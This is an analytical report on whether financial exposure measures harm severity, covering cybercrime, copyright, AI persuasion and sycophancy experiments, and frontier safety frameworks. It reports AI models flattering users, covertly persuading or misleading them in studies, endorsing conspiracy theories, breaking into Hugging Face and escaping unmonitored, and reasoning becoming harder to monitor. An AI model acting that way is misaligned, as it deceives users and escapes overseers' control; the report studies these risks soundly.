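Victims' financial losses can be a poor guide to severity even when the figures are accurate. Sextortion is the crime of threatening to publish sexual images of someone unless they pay or send more images. In 2025 the FBI received 11,316 sextortion complaints from people under 20, with average losses of about $115, and 6,121 from people aged 60 or over, with average losses of about $2,400. Measured by average loss, the crime looks 21 times as bad for the older victims. But teenagers have less money to take, and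 the FBI has linked sextortion of minors to at least 20 suicides between October 2021 and March 2023. At the US Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per death, 20 deaths count as $284 million, more than 200 times the total that victims under 20 reported losing in 2025.

Ransomware can also kill. Doyle and Moschetta write in *Tracking the unseen* (2026) that cybercriminals used to avoid attacks that might directly cause deaths, but that shutting down services such as hospitals has become common. In June 2024 an attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company, disrupted blood tests in London, and King's College Hospital later confirmed that the delays had contributed to a patient's death. Lukosiute and colleagues leave deaths out of their estimate. They also leave out victims' trauma, lost trust in online services, and the suffering of people whom traffickers force to run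 scams, and think such harms may well exceed the costs they counted.

### People who didn't choose the insecure system

The Change Healthcare attackers used a stolen password to get in through a remote-access system without multi-factor authentication. They took data on about 193 million people, most of whom had probably never heard of the company because their doctors, pharmacies or insurers had chosen it. UnitedHealth's $3.1 billion comes to about $16 per person, but it mainly covered repairs and the company's own lost business. UnitedHealth offered patients two years of free credit monitoring. Many hospitals and clinics went unpaid for weeks, and UnitedHealth lent them more than $9 billion, which they had to repay.

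Two cyberattacks on British companies in 2025 show that ranking harms by insured losses can be badly misleading. The retailer Marks & Spencer expected to lose about £300 million in profit from the attack on it, and its insurers paid £100 million. Later that year, an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that grades cyberattacks, estimated that this attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance.

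| | Marks & Spencer | Jaguar Land Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss | £300 million | £1.9 billion |
| Insurers paid the company | £100 million | Reportedly nothing |
| Insured share | About a third | Reportedly 0% |

The first estimate is one company's lost profit, while the second is a loss to the whole economy. But Jaguar Land Rover alone bore more than half of the £1.9 billion, at least three times what Marks & Spencer lost, and it still ranks lower by insured loss. The rest, up to £950 million, fell mostly on suppliers, dealers and local businesses. Some small suppliers laid off workers, who had no say in how the carmaker protected its computers.

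A firm that looks only at its own losses may conclude that it spends enough on security. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes Romanosky's study of more than 12,000 incidents, in which the average cost to a firm was $6 million but the median was $170,000, about the same as a typical yearly security budget. Romanosky's suggestion that firms may be spending the right amount makes sense from the firm's point of view, but that amount may not be right for customers whose stolen data criminals later use for fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues include fraud in their total partly because it is how a company's data breach usually harms people.

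People who never become victims also spend money on protection. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarizes a 2013 study by Anderson and others, which found that spending to prevent typical online fraud was about ten times as large as the direct losses. None of that spending counts toward the financial exposure of the companies whose weak security makes it necessary.

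### A large payment for pirated books

Financial exposure can also be large when the measurable harm is fairly small. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is the best example in AI. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on the books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled within three months of the ruling.

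US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 in damages for each registered work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. The settlement covers about 482,000 works, so a court could have awarded between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees, and authors and publishers usually share that payment.

If the direct loss from each pirated copy was one sale at $20, the payment was about 155 times the loss. Under Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, that would be the right amount if only one in 155 illegal copies led to a payment. Authors may also have lost more than a sale, since they might have charged an AI company more than $20 for permission to use a book.

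Many of the seven million copies were duplicates, but many others were of books that the settlement excludes, for example because nobody had registered their US copyright in time. Anthropic copied those books in the same way, but their authors receive nothing from the settlement. The settlement also doesn't pay anyone for competition from books written by AI, which is what many writers fear most.

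The payment per work isn't very different from the $1,825 and $2,900 per person in the iTutorGroup and SafeRent cases. The total is hundreds of times larger because the law let lawyers combine 482,000 claims with a known minimum value. No register shows which job applicants an AI system wrongly marked down, and federal law sets no minimum payment for each of them.

### What a few chosen cases can show

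A single clear case can disprove the claim that financial exposure always rises with harm. The two British cyberattacks disprove it for insured losses, and the sextortion figures disprove it for the money victims report losing. Cases can also show how exposure and harm diverge, for example when a record of applicants' ages is missing, but they can't show how often this happens.

The way cases become known makes payments an even more misleading measure of severity. Suppose there are 400 AI incidents, half of them severe and half mild. In each half, 100 lead to large payments and 100 to small ones, so payment and severity are unrelated. Suppose also that journalists and researchers write about every incident that was severe or led to a large payment, and ignore the 100 mild incidents with small payments. Among the 300 they write about, every mild incident led to a large payment, but only half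 of the severe ones did. Anyone who studied only those 300 would wrongly conclude that worse harms tend to lead to smaller payments.

Known cases may also make payments seem to follow harm more closely than they do. Lawsuits produce much of the evidence about who suffered harm and how badly, so harms that nobody sued over may remain unknown.

Having few cases also makes a rank correlation hard to interpret. The correlation is 1 if two lists put the cases in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. With six cases, unrelated lists often look similar by chance, so a correlation must be at least 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual test. With 30 cases, about 0.36 is enough.

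A fair test of whether payments follow harm would draw a random sample from a complete list of incidents, such as a list of those that companies must report by law. One group of researchers would grade the severity of each harm without knowing what anyone had paid. Another would record all the payments, including the cases where nothing was paid. The second group would have to allow time for payments to be made, because someone who had recorded Robodebt's payments in 2019 would have missed nearly all of the money.

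## Do small effects on many people's beliefs add up?

Epistemic harm, or damage to what people know and how they come to know it, leaves even fewer payment records than discrimination or cybercrime, because people rarely sue over a false belief or a changed opinion. Critics of using financial exposure to measure severity think this harm could be severe even though nobody has priced it. Skeptics think the effect on each person is too small or too brief to matter much. Recent experiments have tested whether chatbots change people's opinions, whether users believe false or flattering answers, and whether ideas become more alike when many people use the same models.

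### One persuasive conversation

The largest effects come from conversations in which an AI openly argues for a position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

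| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | About 12.9 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

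In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

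The participants were paid and had agreed to talk, and many had no strong view to defend. Opinions about candidates seem harder to change. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* describes an experiment with more than 2,000 American adults in which preferences shifted by only a couple of points.

Outside an experiment, a persuader also has to get people to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. An experiment that pays people to chat mostly measures acceptance. If only 2% of voters would agree to a conversation that converts 10% of the people who have it, the conversation would convert 0.2% of voters.

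### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

A chatbot that people use for other things already has their attention. To test whether such a chatbot could change political views, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

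Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

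This is the best evidence so far against the fear that chatbots will quietly change how people vote. But it covers one policy over eight weeks, and the chatbot could discuss the policy only if users brought it up. A 1-point effect is also hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2 points between two of them on a yes-or-no question. A simple comparison would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect a 1-point effect reliably, though adjusting for people's earlier views would lower that number.

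Arguments from real-world evidence face the same difficulty. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a forum post, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now, and that they aren't. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments. They are probably right that no chatbot has moved electorates by ten points. But a shift of one point could easily go unnoticed, because an election has no control group and most polls have a margin of error of about three points.

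### False answers that people believe

Giving someone a false belief is more clearly harmful than changing their opinion, since the new opinion may be better. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of people surveyed said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. A survey can count only the errors that people noticed, which are the least likely to mislead them.

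*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI errors that people miss. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an AI. In one of the four experiments, the AI argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. For some participants, the AI had also been wrong in all four earlier conversations. Of these, 21% gave in on the last question if the researchers had told them the correct answer each time, compared with 48% if nobody had told them.

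Without feedback, people were no better at resisting an AI with a terrible record, which persuaded 48% of them, than one with a perfect record, which persuaded 38%. The two groups had only 97 people between them, so the difference could be chance. Because the researchers instructed the AI to mislead people about questions that had no consequences for them, the 48% is not an estimate of how often ordinary chatbots mislead their users. The result does suggest that people learn whom to trust by finding out who was right. On questions about history, diet or relationships, they may not find out for years, if ever.

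AI can also correct false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief. A later correction reversed the increase, and telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI that used factual arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 to 14 points.

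The net effect of AI on belief is the false beliefs it causes minus those it corrects, and nobody has good figures for either. Sharma and colleagues found users who adopted and then acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, but a count of such cases would not show how many people Claude had talked out of a conspiracy theory.

### Flattering answers

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one less ready to agree. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt about one point more in the right than the others, and were about half a point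 less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the AI than if they didn't. Those who talked to the AI were also slightly more accurate when a question had a correct answer. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

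This is probably because even a flattering adviser mentions things people hadn't considered. When the researchers made the AI much more sycophantic, the benefit mostly disappeared, but people still didn't end up significantly further apart than people who didn't use AI.

The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI at all. Using today's chatbots could be worse than using franker ones and still better than deciding alone. How much harm they do depends on what people would have done otherwise, and someone who would have asked an honest friend loses more than someone who would have asked nobody. Quarrels also differ from investments because the user hears only their own side of the quarrel.

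Other evidence is more worrying. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), an ordinary chatbot made people 5.4 points more confident as they tried to work out a hidden rule behind some numbers. The paper argues that people become too sure of a theory when an AI keeps supplying examples that fit it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the claim in its title on five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. Given a choice, most people picked the sycophantic AI because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. The effect could therefore grow as people turn to AI instead of friends who might disagree with them, but three weeks is too short to tell.

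### When many people use the same models

The AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought people's choices closer together. That is good if their first leanings were mistakes, but it could also mean that fewer ideas circulate. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites several studies in which AI help made people's writing and ideas more alike. It adds a mathematical model of how repeated use could cause this and when personalized AI could prevent it.

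Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, some of them with ideas from an AI. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. In a larger experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from an AI, before asking for their own. When people saw a lot of AI ideas, the group's ideas became more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. Perhaps AI makes people's ideas more alike when everyone starts from its suggestions, but more varied when they see those suggestions alongside other people's. Both experiments used short creative tasks, so they don't show what years of shared AI use would do to science or politics.

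Statistics gives a reason to care about the narrowing. When many people estimate something, their separate mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes they share do not. If σ is each person's typical error, n the number of people, and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors, then:

Typical error of the group's average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose 10,000 people estimate the cost of a policy, each with a typical error of $20 million, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their estimates will typically be wrong by $0.2 million. Now suppose they all consult the same AI, which halves each person's typical error to $10 million but gives the errors a correlation of 0.1. The average will typically be wrong by about $3.2 million, 16 times as much as before, even though each person's estimate is typically more accurate.

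The example exaggerates the change, because people who read the same newspapers already share mistakes. But it shows why asking individual users whether AI helped them, or whether they lost money, can't reveal this kind of harm.

### From opinion scales to votes

An average shift in opinion can't be read as a number of people who changed sides. If 1,000 people move by 10 points on average, all of them may have moved by 10, or 200 may have moved by 50 while the rest stayed where they were. Someone whose support for a policy goes from 20 to 30 out of 100 still opposes it. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the people who changed sides. Among those who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Some of them might have changed their answer without the conversation.

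The second mistake is assuming that effects simply add up over time. If each period of persuasion shifts opinion by d, and a share r of the effect survives from one period to the next, then after n periods:

Total shift = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If nothing fades, r is 1 and the total is simply d × n.

In an invented referendum, ten million people will vote on an economic proposal that would normally lose by 200,000 votes, or 51% to 49%. Four million of them use the same chatbot, and half of those users oppose the proposal. For 48 weeks, the chatbot secretly argues for it. Every eight weeks, it converts 1% of the opponents who use it, the effect that Velez and colleagues found. In the Hackenburg experiments, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after ten months. If effects fade at a steady rate, about 70% of the effect remains after each eight-week period.

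| | Effects fade (r = 0.7) | Effects last (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total shift among opponents who use the chatbot | 2.9 points | 6 points |
| Votes that switch | About 59,000 | 120,000 |
| Change in the margin | About 118,000 | 240,000 |
| Result | The proposal loses by about 82,000 | The proposal wins by 40,000 |

Each switched vote changes the margin by two because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. Given the same evidence about eight weeks of persuasion, the chatbot changes the result under only one of the two assumptions. If the proposal had been losing by 100,000 votes, it would win under both, and if it had been losing by a million, it would lose under both. The effect on each person is the same in all these cases, but government policy changes in only some of them.

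Effects can also cancel out. A rival chatbot might argue for the other side, or this chatbot might argue against whatever each user believed, as the one in the experiment did. It would then convert supporters as well as opponents, and with equal numbers of each, the result wouldn't change. Effects could instead compound if people who changed their minds persuaded their friends, or if early false beliefs made later ones easier to accept. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis depends on something like this compounding, but none of these experiments measured it.

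The referendum example also assumes that people vote the way they answer surveys. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI could get people to take actions such as signing petitions, but that its effects on people's opinions were uncorrelated with its effects on their actions. The true value of the 1% starting figure could also be zero, which would make every total in the table zero.

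What a campaign pays to persuade voters doesn't measure the public's loss. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter using chatbots, compared with $100 using traditional methods. At the chatbot prices, switching the 100,000 votes needed to tie the referendum would cost $4.8 million to $7.5 million. The public's loss from the changed result could be much larger or smaller. If the chatbot's arguments were true and the proposal was good, voters might even gain from the policy, though they would still have reason to object to the secrecy.

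### Who could claim compensation

False answers are the easiest of these effects to turn into a legal claim, provided someone loses money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages because its chatbot had given him wrong information about refunds for bereaved travelers. Moffatt had a record of the chat, a ticket and a clear loss. Someone who believes a false answer about history or vaccines usually has none of these, and if the belief later leads to a bad decision, they may not remember where it came from.

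A voter secretly persuaded by a chatbot has lost no money, and a US federal court would probably want evidence of a more concrete injury than a changed opinion. The losing side in a referendum would have to show which votes the chatbot had switched. A state attorney general would have a better chance of winning a case if the developer had advertised the chatbot as neutral, but any penalty would depend more on the advertising than on the number of votes switched.

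In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, users rated flattering advice as better and were more willing to come back for more. A friend who never got an apology because of that advice may have reason to complain, but no law requires the chatbot's developer to compensate them. Nobody could claim compensation for a narrower range of ideas, since each user may be better off and the people who would have benefited from the missing ideas can't know what they were.

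The developer in the invented referendum might therefore owe nothing even if its chatbot changed the result, and it would also owe nothing if the chatbot changed no votes, so its lack of financial exposure is no evidence of how large the harm was.

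## How frontier safety frameworks use these measures

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a set threshold. Developers use the definition of severity in these policies to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all define severity by harm to the world, not by their own financial exposure, but their policies still leave out many of the harms that financial exposure misses.

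### From a definition to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows each step between a definition of harm and a release. For hacking, the steps are:

1. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage to the economy.
2. It chooses areas in which AI could cause that much harm. It tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.
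3. For each area, it describes abilities that would make severe harm more likely, called capability thresholds. A model is "High" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
4. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker might get around refusals. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask experts to test further.
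5. If the model is High, staff must describe the safeguards, such as blocking harmful requests and protecting the model from theft, and show how well they work.
6. The group recommends whether to release the model, senior leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The death and dollar figures matter only at the start. At release, the group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and nobody has to estimate how many people the model might kill.

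OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher than the one in California's SB 53. OpenAI's "thousands" of people is at least 40 times the law's threshold of 50, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 200 times the law's $1 billion. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

### What happened when a model reached Critical

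OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. The company had expected to update the framework before any model got there. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused work on Astra, put its largest training run on hold, and said on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework.

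OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), experts testing the model had seen it find previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and build working attacks on them. OpenAI also found that the model's written reasoning had become much harder to monitor.

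*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives OpenAI's other reason for stronger safeguards, which is that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. That incident would rank low by financial exposure because it affected no customer data, but OpenAI responded with monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing needs and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. An incident can reveal a dangerous ability while causing little financial loss, and capability thresholds let a company act on that ability before a larger loss.

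### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks an area only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. Applying them to three harms shows what they let through:

| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic | Biased hiring by one shared model | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes | Doubtful at that scale | Disputed |
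| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | OpenAI thinks so | Yes | Not yet |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | Probably not | Only if it also kills people or costs money |
| Net new | Not achievable at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Yes | No | Yes, if the theory is right |

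Gradual disempowerment fits the last criterion well, because a slow harm can qualify if it is irreversible. It fits the definition of severe harm less easily. People who permanently lost all influence over their government, but stayed healthy and well fed, would have suffered neither a grave injury nor economic damage.

The last criterion excludes more ordinary diffuse harms than any other. It is a sensible test for a decision that must come before release. If a harm arrives slowly and people can repair it, the developer can release the model, watch for problems and fix them, which would not be possible with an engineered virus.

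A harm that people could repair may still go unrepaired. Australia could have stopped Robodebt at any time, but it ran for four years. OpenAI's criterion is based on whether a remedy is feasible, not on whether anyone is likely to notice the harm and provide one. People are least likely to notice when each loss is small.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. According to the change log for version 2, OpenAI will now handle it outside the framework, through its rules for how models should behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria but doesn't say which one it fails. It also says many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

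Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing and points to the old Critical threshold, which described content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Content that persuasive would plainly be dangerous. Mowshowitz also argues that needing society's help doesn't excuse the developer. OpenAI's approach to biological weapons supports this, since the company recommends better public preparation for pandemics and still tests its models.

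The persuasion experiments are a better argument for OpenAI's position than the one it made. Most of the effect of a conversation had faded after ten months, and hidden persuasion over eight weeks changed little, so today's models are far below the old Critical threshold. But the fact that no model has crossed a threshold isn't a reason to remove it, and OpenAI tracked hacking long before any model was Critical. A temporary change of opinion can also do lasting damage if people vote before it fades.

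### A second framework for the law

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework uses the legal figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, but only as examples of the risks it covers. It leaves out serious injuries, which California counts along with deaths.

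The new document cuts the amount of money that counts as severe by a factor of at least 200, but its capability thresholds hardly change. Its Tier 3 for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, Tier 2 closely follows High, and the tiers for biological and chemical weapons also match. OpenAI could reply that the first model able to help cause $1 billion of damage would also be able to help cause $200 billion. This may be true of pandemics, but it is less likely for cyberattacks, since the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, more than twice California's figure, without help from any model at this level. OpenAI seems to have based the thresholds on what it thinks it can test and guard against, and added the harm figures afterwards.

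OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The estimates it describes are tiers of ability, with no numbers of deaths or dollars. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to consider. It argues that monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing before release, because influence operations depend on how people use a model. This is reasonable for a campaign that runs thousands of fake accounts, but it doesn't help if the model itself misleads ordinary users. OpenAI could test for that before release, as researchers did in the persuasion experiments.

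### Anthropic's move away from numbers

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, has no such figures. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Anthropic addresses SB 53's figures in separate documents.

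For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the policy defines a catastrophe as consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is 300,000 times California's threshold of 50. The comparison covers deaths, lost income and closed schools without putting a price on any of them. People could still dispute whether a weapon meets the definition if it killed far fewer people than COVID-19 but did more economic damage.

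Anthropic recently changed this threshold. An earlier version, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" COVID-19. In April 2026, Anthropic admitted that many models already met a literal reading of "significantly help" and said it would probably revise the wording. The threshold now depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. The new definition covers a smaller harm, which on its own would make the policy look stricter, but it also requires a more demanding ability, which could mean that fewer models cross the threshold.

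Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the work people rely on them for, and one for automated research. None is for hacking. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic put off setting one in version 2.2 and dropped the category in version 3.0. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview model met OpenAI's definition of High for cybersecurity, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic still limited access to the model because of its hacking ability, but with no published threshold, outsiders couldn't have known in advance what the company would do.

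Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is a form of cost-benefit analysis without a common unit, so outsiders can read the reasoning but can't work out how much risk Anthropic would accept for a given benefit.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind includes expected harm in its thresholds. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model crosses the threshold for hacking if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means beyond what attackers could cause without generative AI. This is closer to a measure of severity than OpenAI's list of abilities, but DeepMind doesn't say how much harm counts as severe, so the outside reviewers of its safety case had to choose their own figures.

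Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model would cross it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow. The chatbot that secretly argued with its users for eight weeks probably wouldn't cross it, because its effect was much too small. It might if DeepMind added up small changes across millions of voters, but "systematically and substantially" seems to describe the effect on each person.

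Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and works backwards to the abilities that would make them possible. It now lists catastrophic outcomes in three domains: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Under the first version of its framework, from February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that made such an outcome possible when nothing else could, and would not release a model that made one significantly easier.

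That version also listed widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which most definitions of catastrophe miss. Ten thousand thefts of $1 million each could fit this description, though they would not be a catastrophe under SB 53. A company can therefore include a diffuse harm in a catastrophic risk framework if it describes the total harm rather than a single incident.

### Why companies test abilities

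All four companies base their decisions mainly on what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, compare this approach with setting a risk threshold, which limits the harm directly. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $10 billion by more than one percentage point. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people care about, but they think risk is too hard to estimate reliably for companies to base decisions directly on it. They recommend that companies choose a risk threshold first, use it to decide which abilities are too dangerous, and then test for those abilities.

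The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes all four companies, has made a similar case for relying on capabilities. A laboratory can find out in a week whether a model can break into a simulated network, but not how many criminals will try, how well hospitals will defend themselves, or how quickly the police will respond.

Most companies have not set a quantified risk tolerance, which states how likely a given harm may be before the company considers it unacceptable. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and found this to be one of the most common gaps. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%.

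Without a stated risk tolerance, nobody can check whether a capability threshold is in the right place. Suppose two companies each say they would accept a one-in-1,000 yearly chance that their model contributes to 1,000 deaths. If one of them sets its threshold where that chance is one in 100, outsiders can say the threshold is too high. If neither company had stated a tolerance, outsiders could say only that the two thresholds differ.

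Companies also have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet a common standard. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so it creates more financial exposure even if it makes people safer.

### Estimating the harm from one kind of attack

Anterola and colleagues tried to connect abilities with harm using their formula for expected yearly harm. Their calculation for ransomware attacks on large companies shows how it works. Without AI:

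50,000 attempts a year × 50% chance of success × $4 million per success = $100 billion

They then assume that AI leads to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these succeed:

5,000 extra attempts × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion

Only one number in these two lines comes from a measurement:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without AI | 50,000 a year | Assumption |
| Success rate without AI | 50% | Assumption |
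| Harm per success | $4 million | Assumption |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 10% | Assumption |
| Success rate of the extra attempts | 60% | Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks |

The first three also have to fit an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues divided that total among ten kinds of attack and chose values that would add up to it, so if one row is too high, another must be too low.

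The 60% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. Applying that rate to real companies is another assumption. An earlier evaluation found 3 successes in 10 attempts, which would halve the added harm to $6 billion. Because the 60% is based on only ten attempts, its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%, which corresponds to $5 billion to $18 billion in added harm.

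Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate in another way, by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack:

60% × 50% × 70% × 65% × 90% × 85% × 80% = 8.4%

At that rate, AI would add only $1.7 billion. They acknowledge the sevenfold difference and leave it unresolved.

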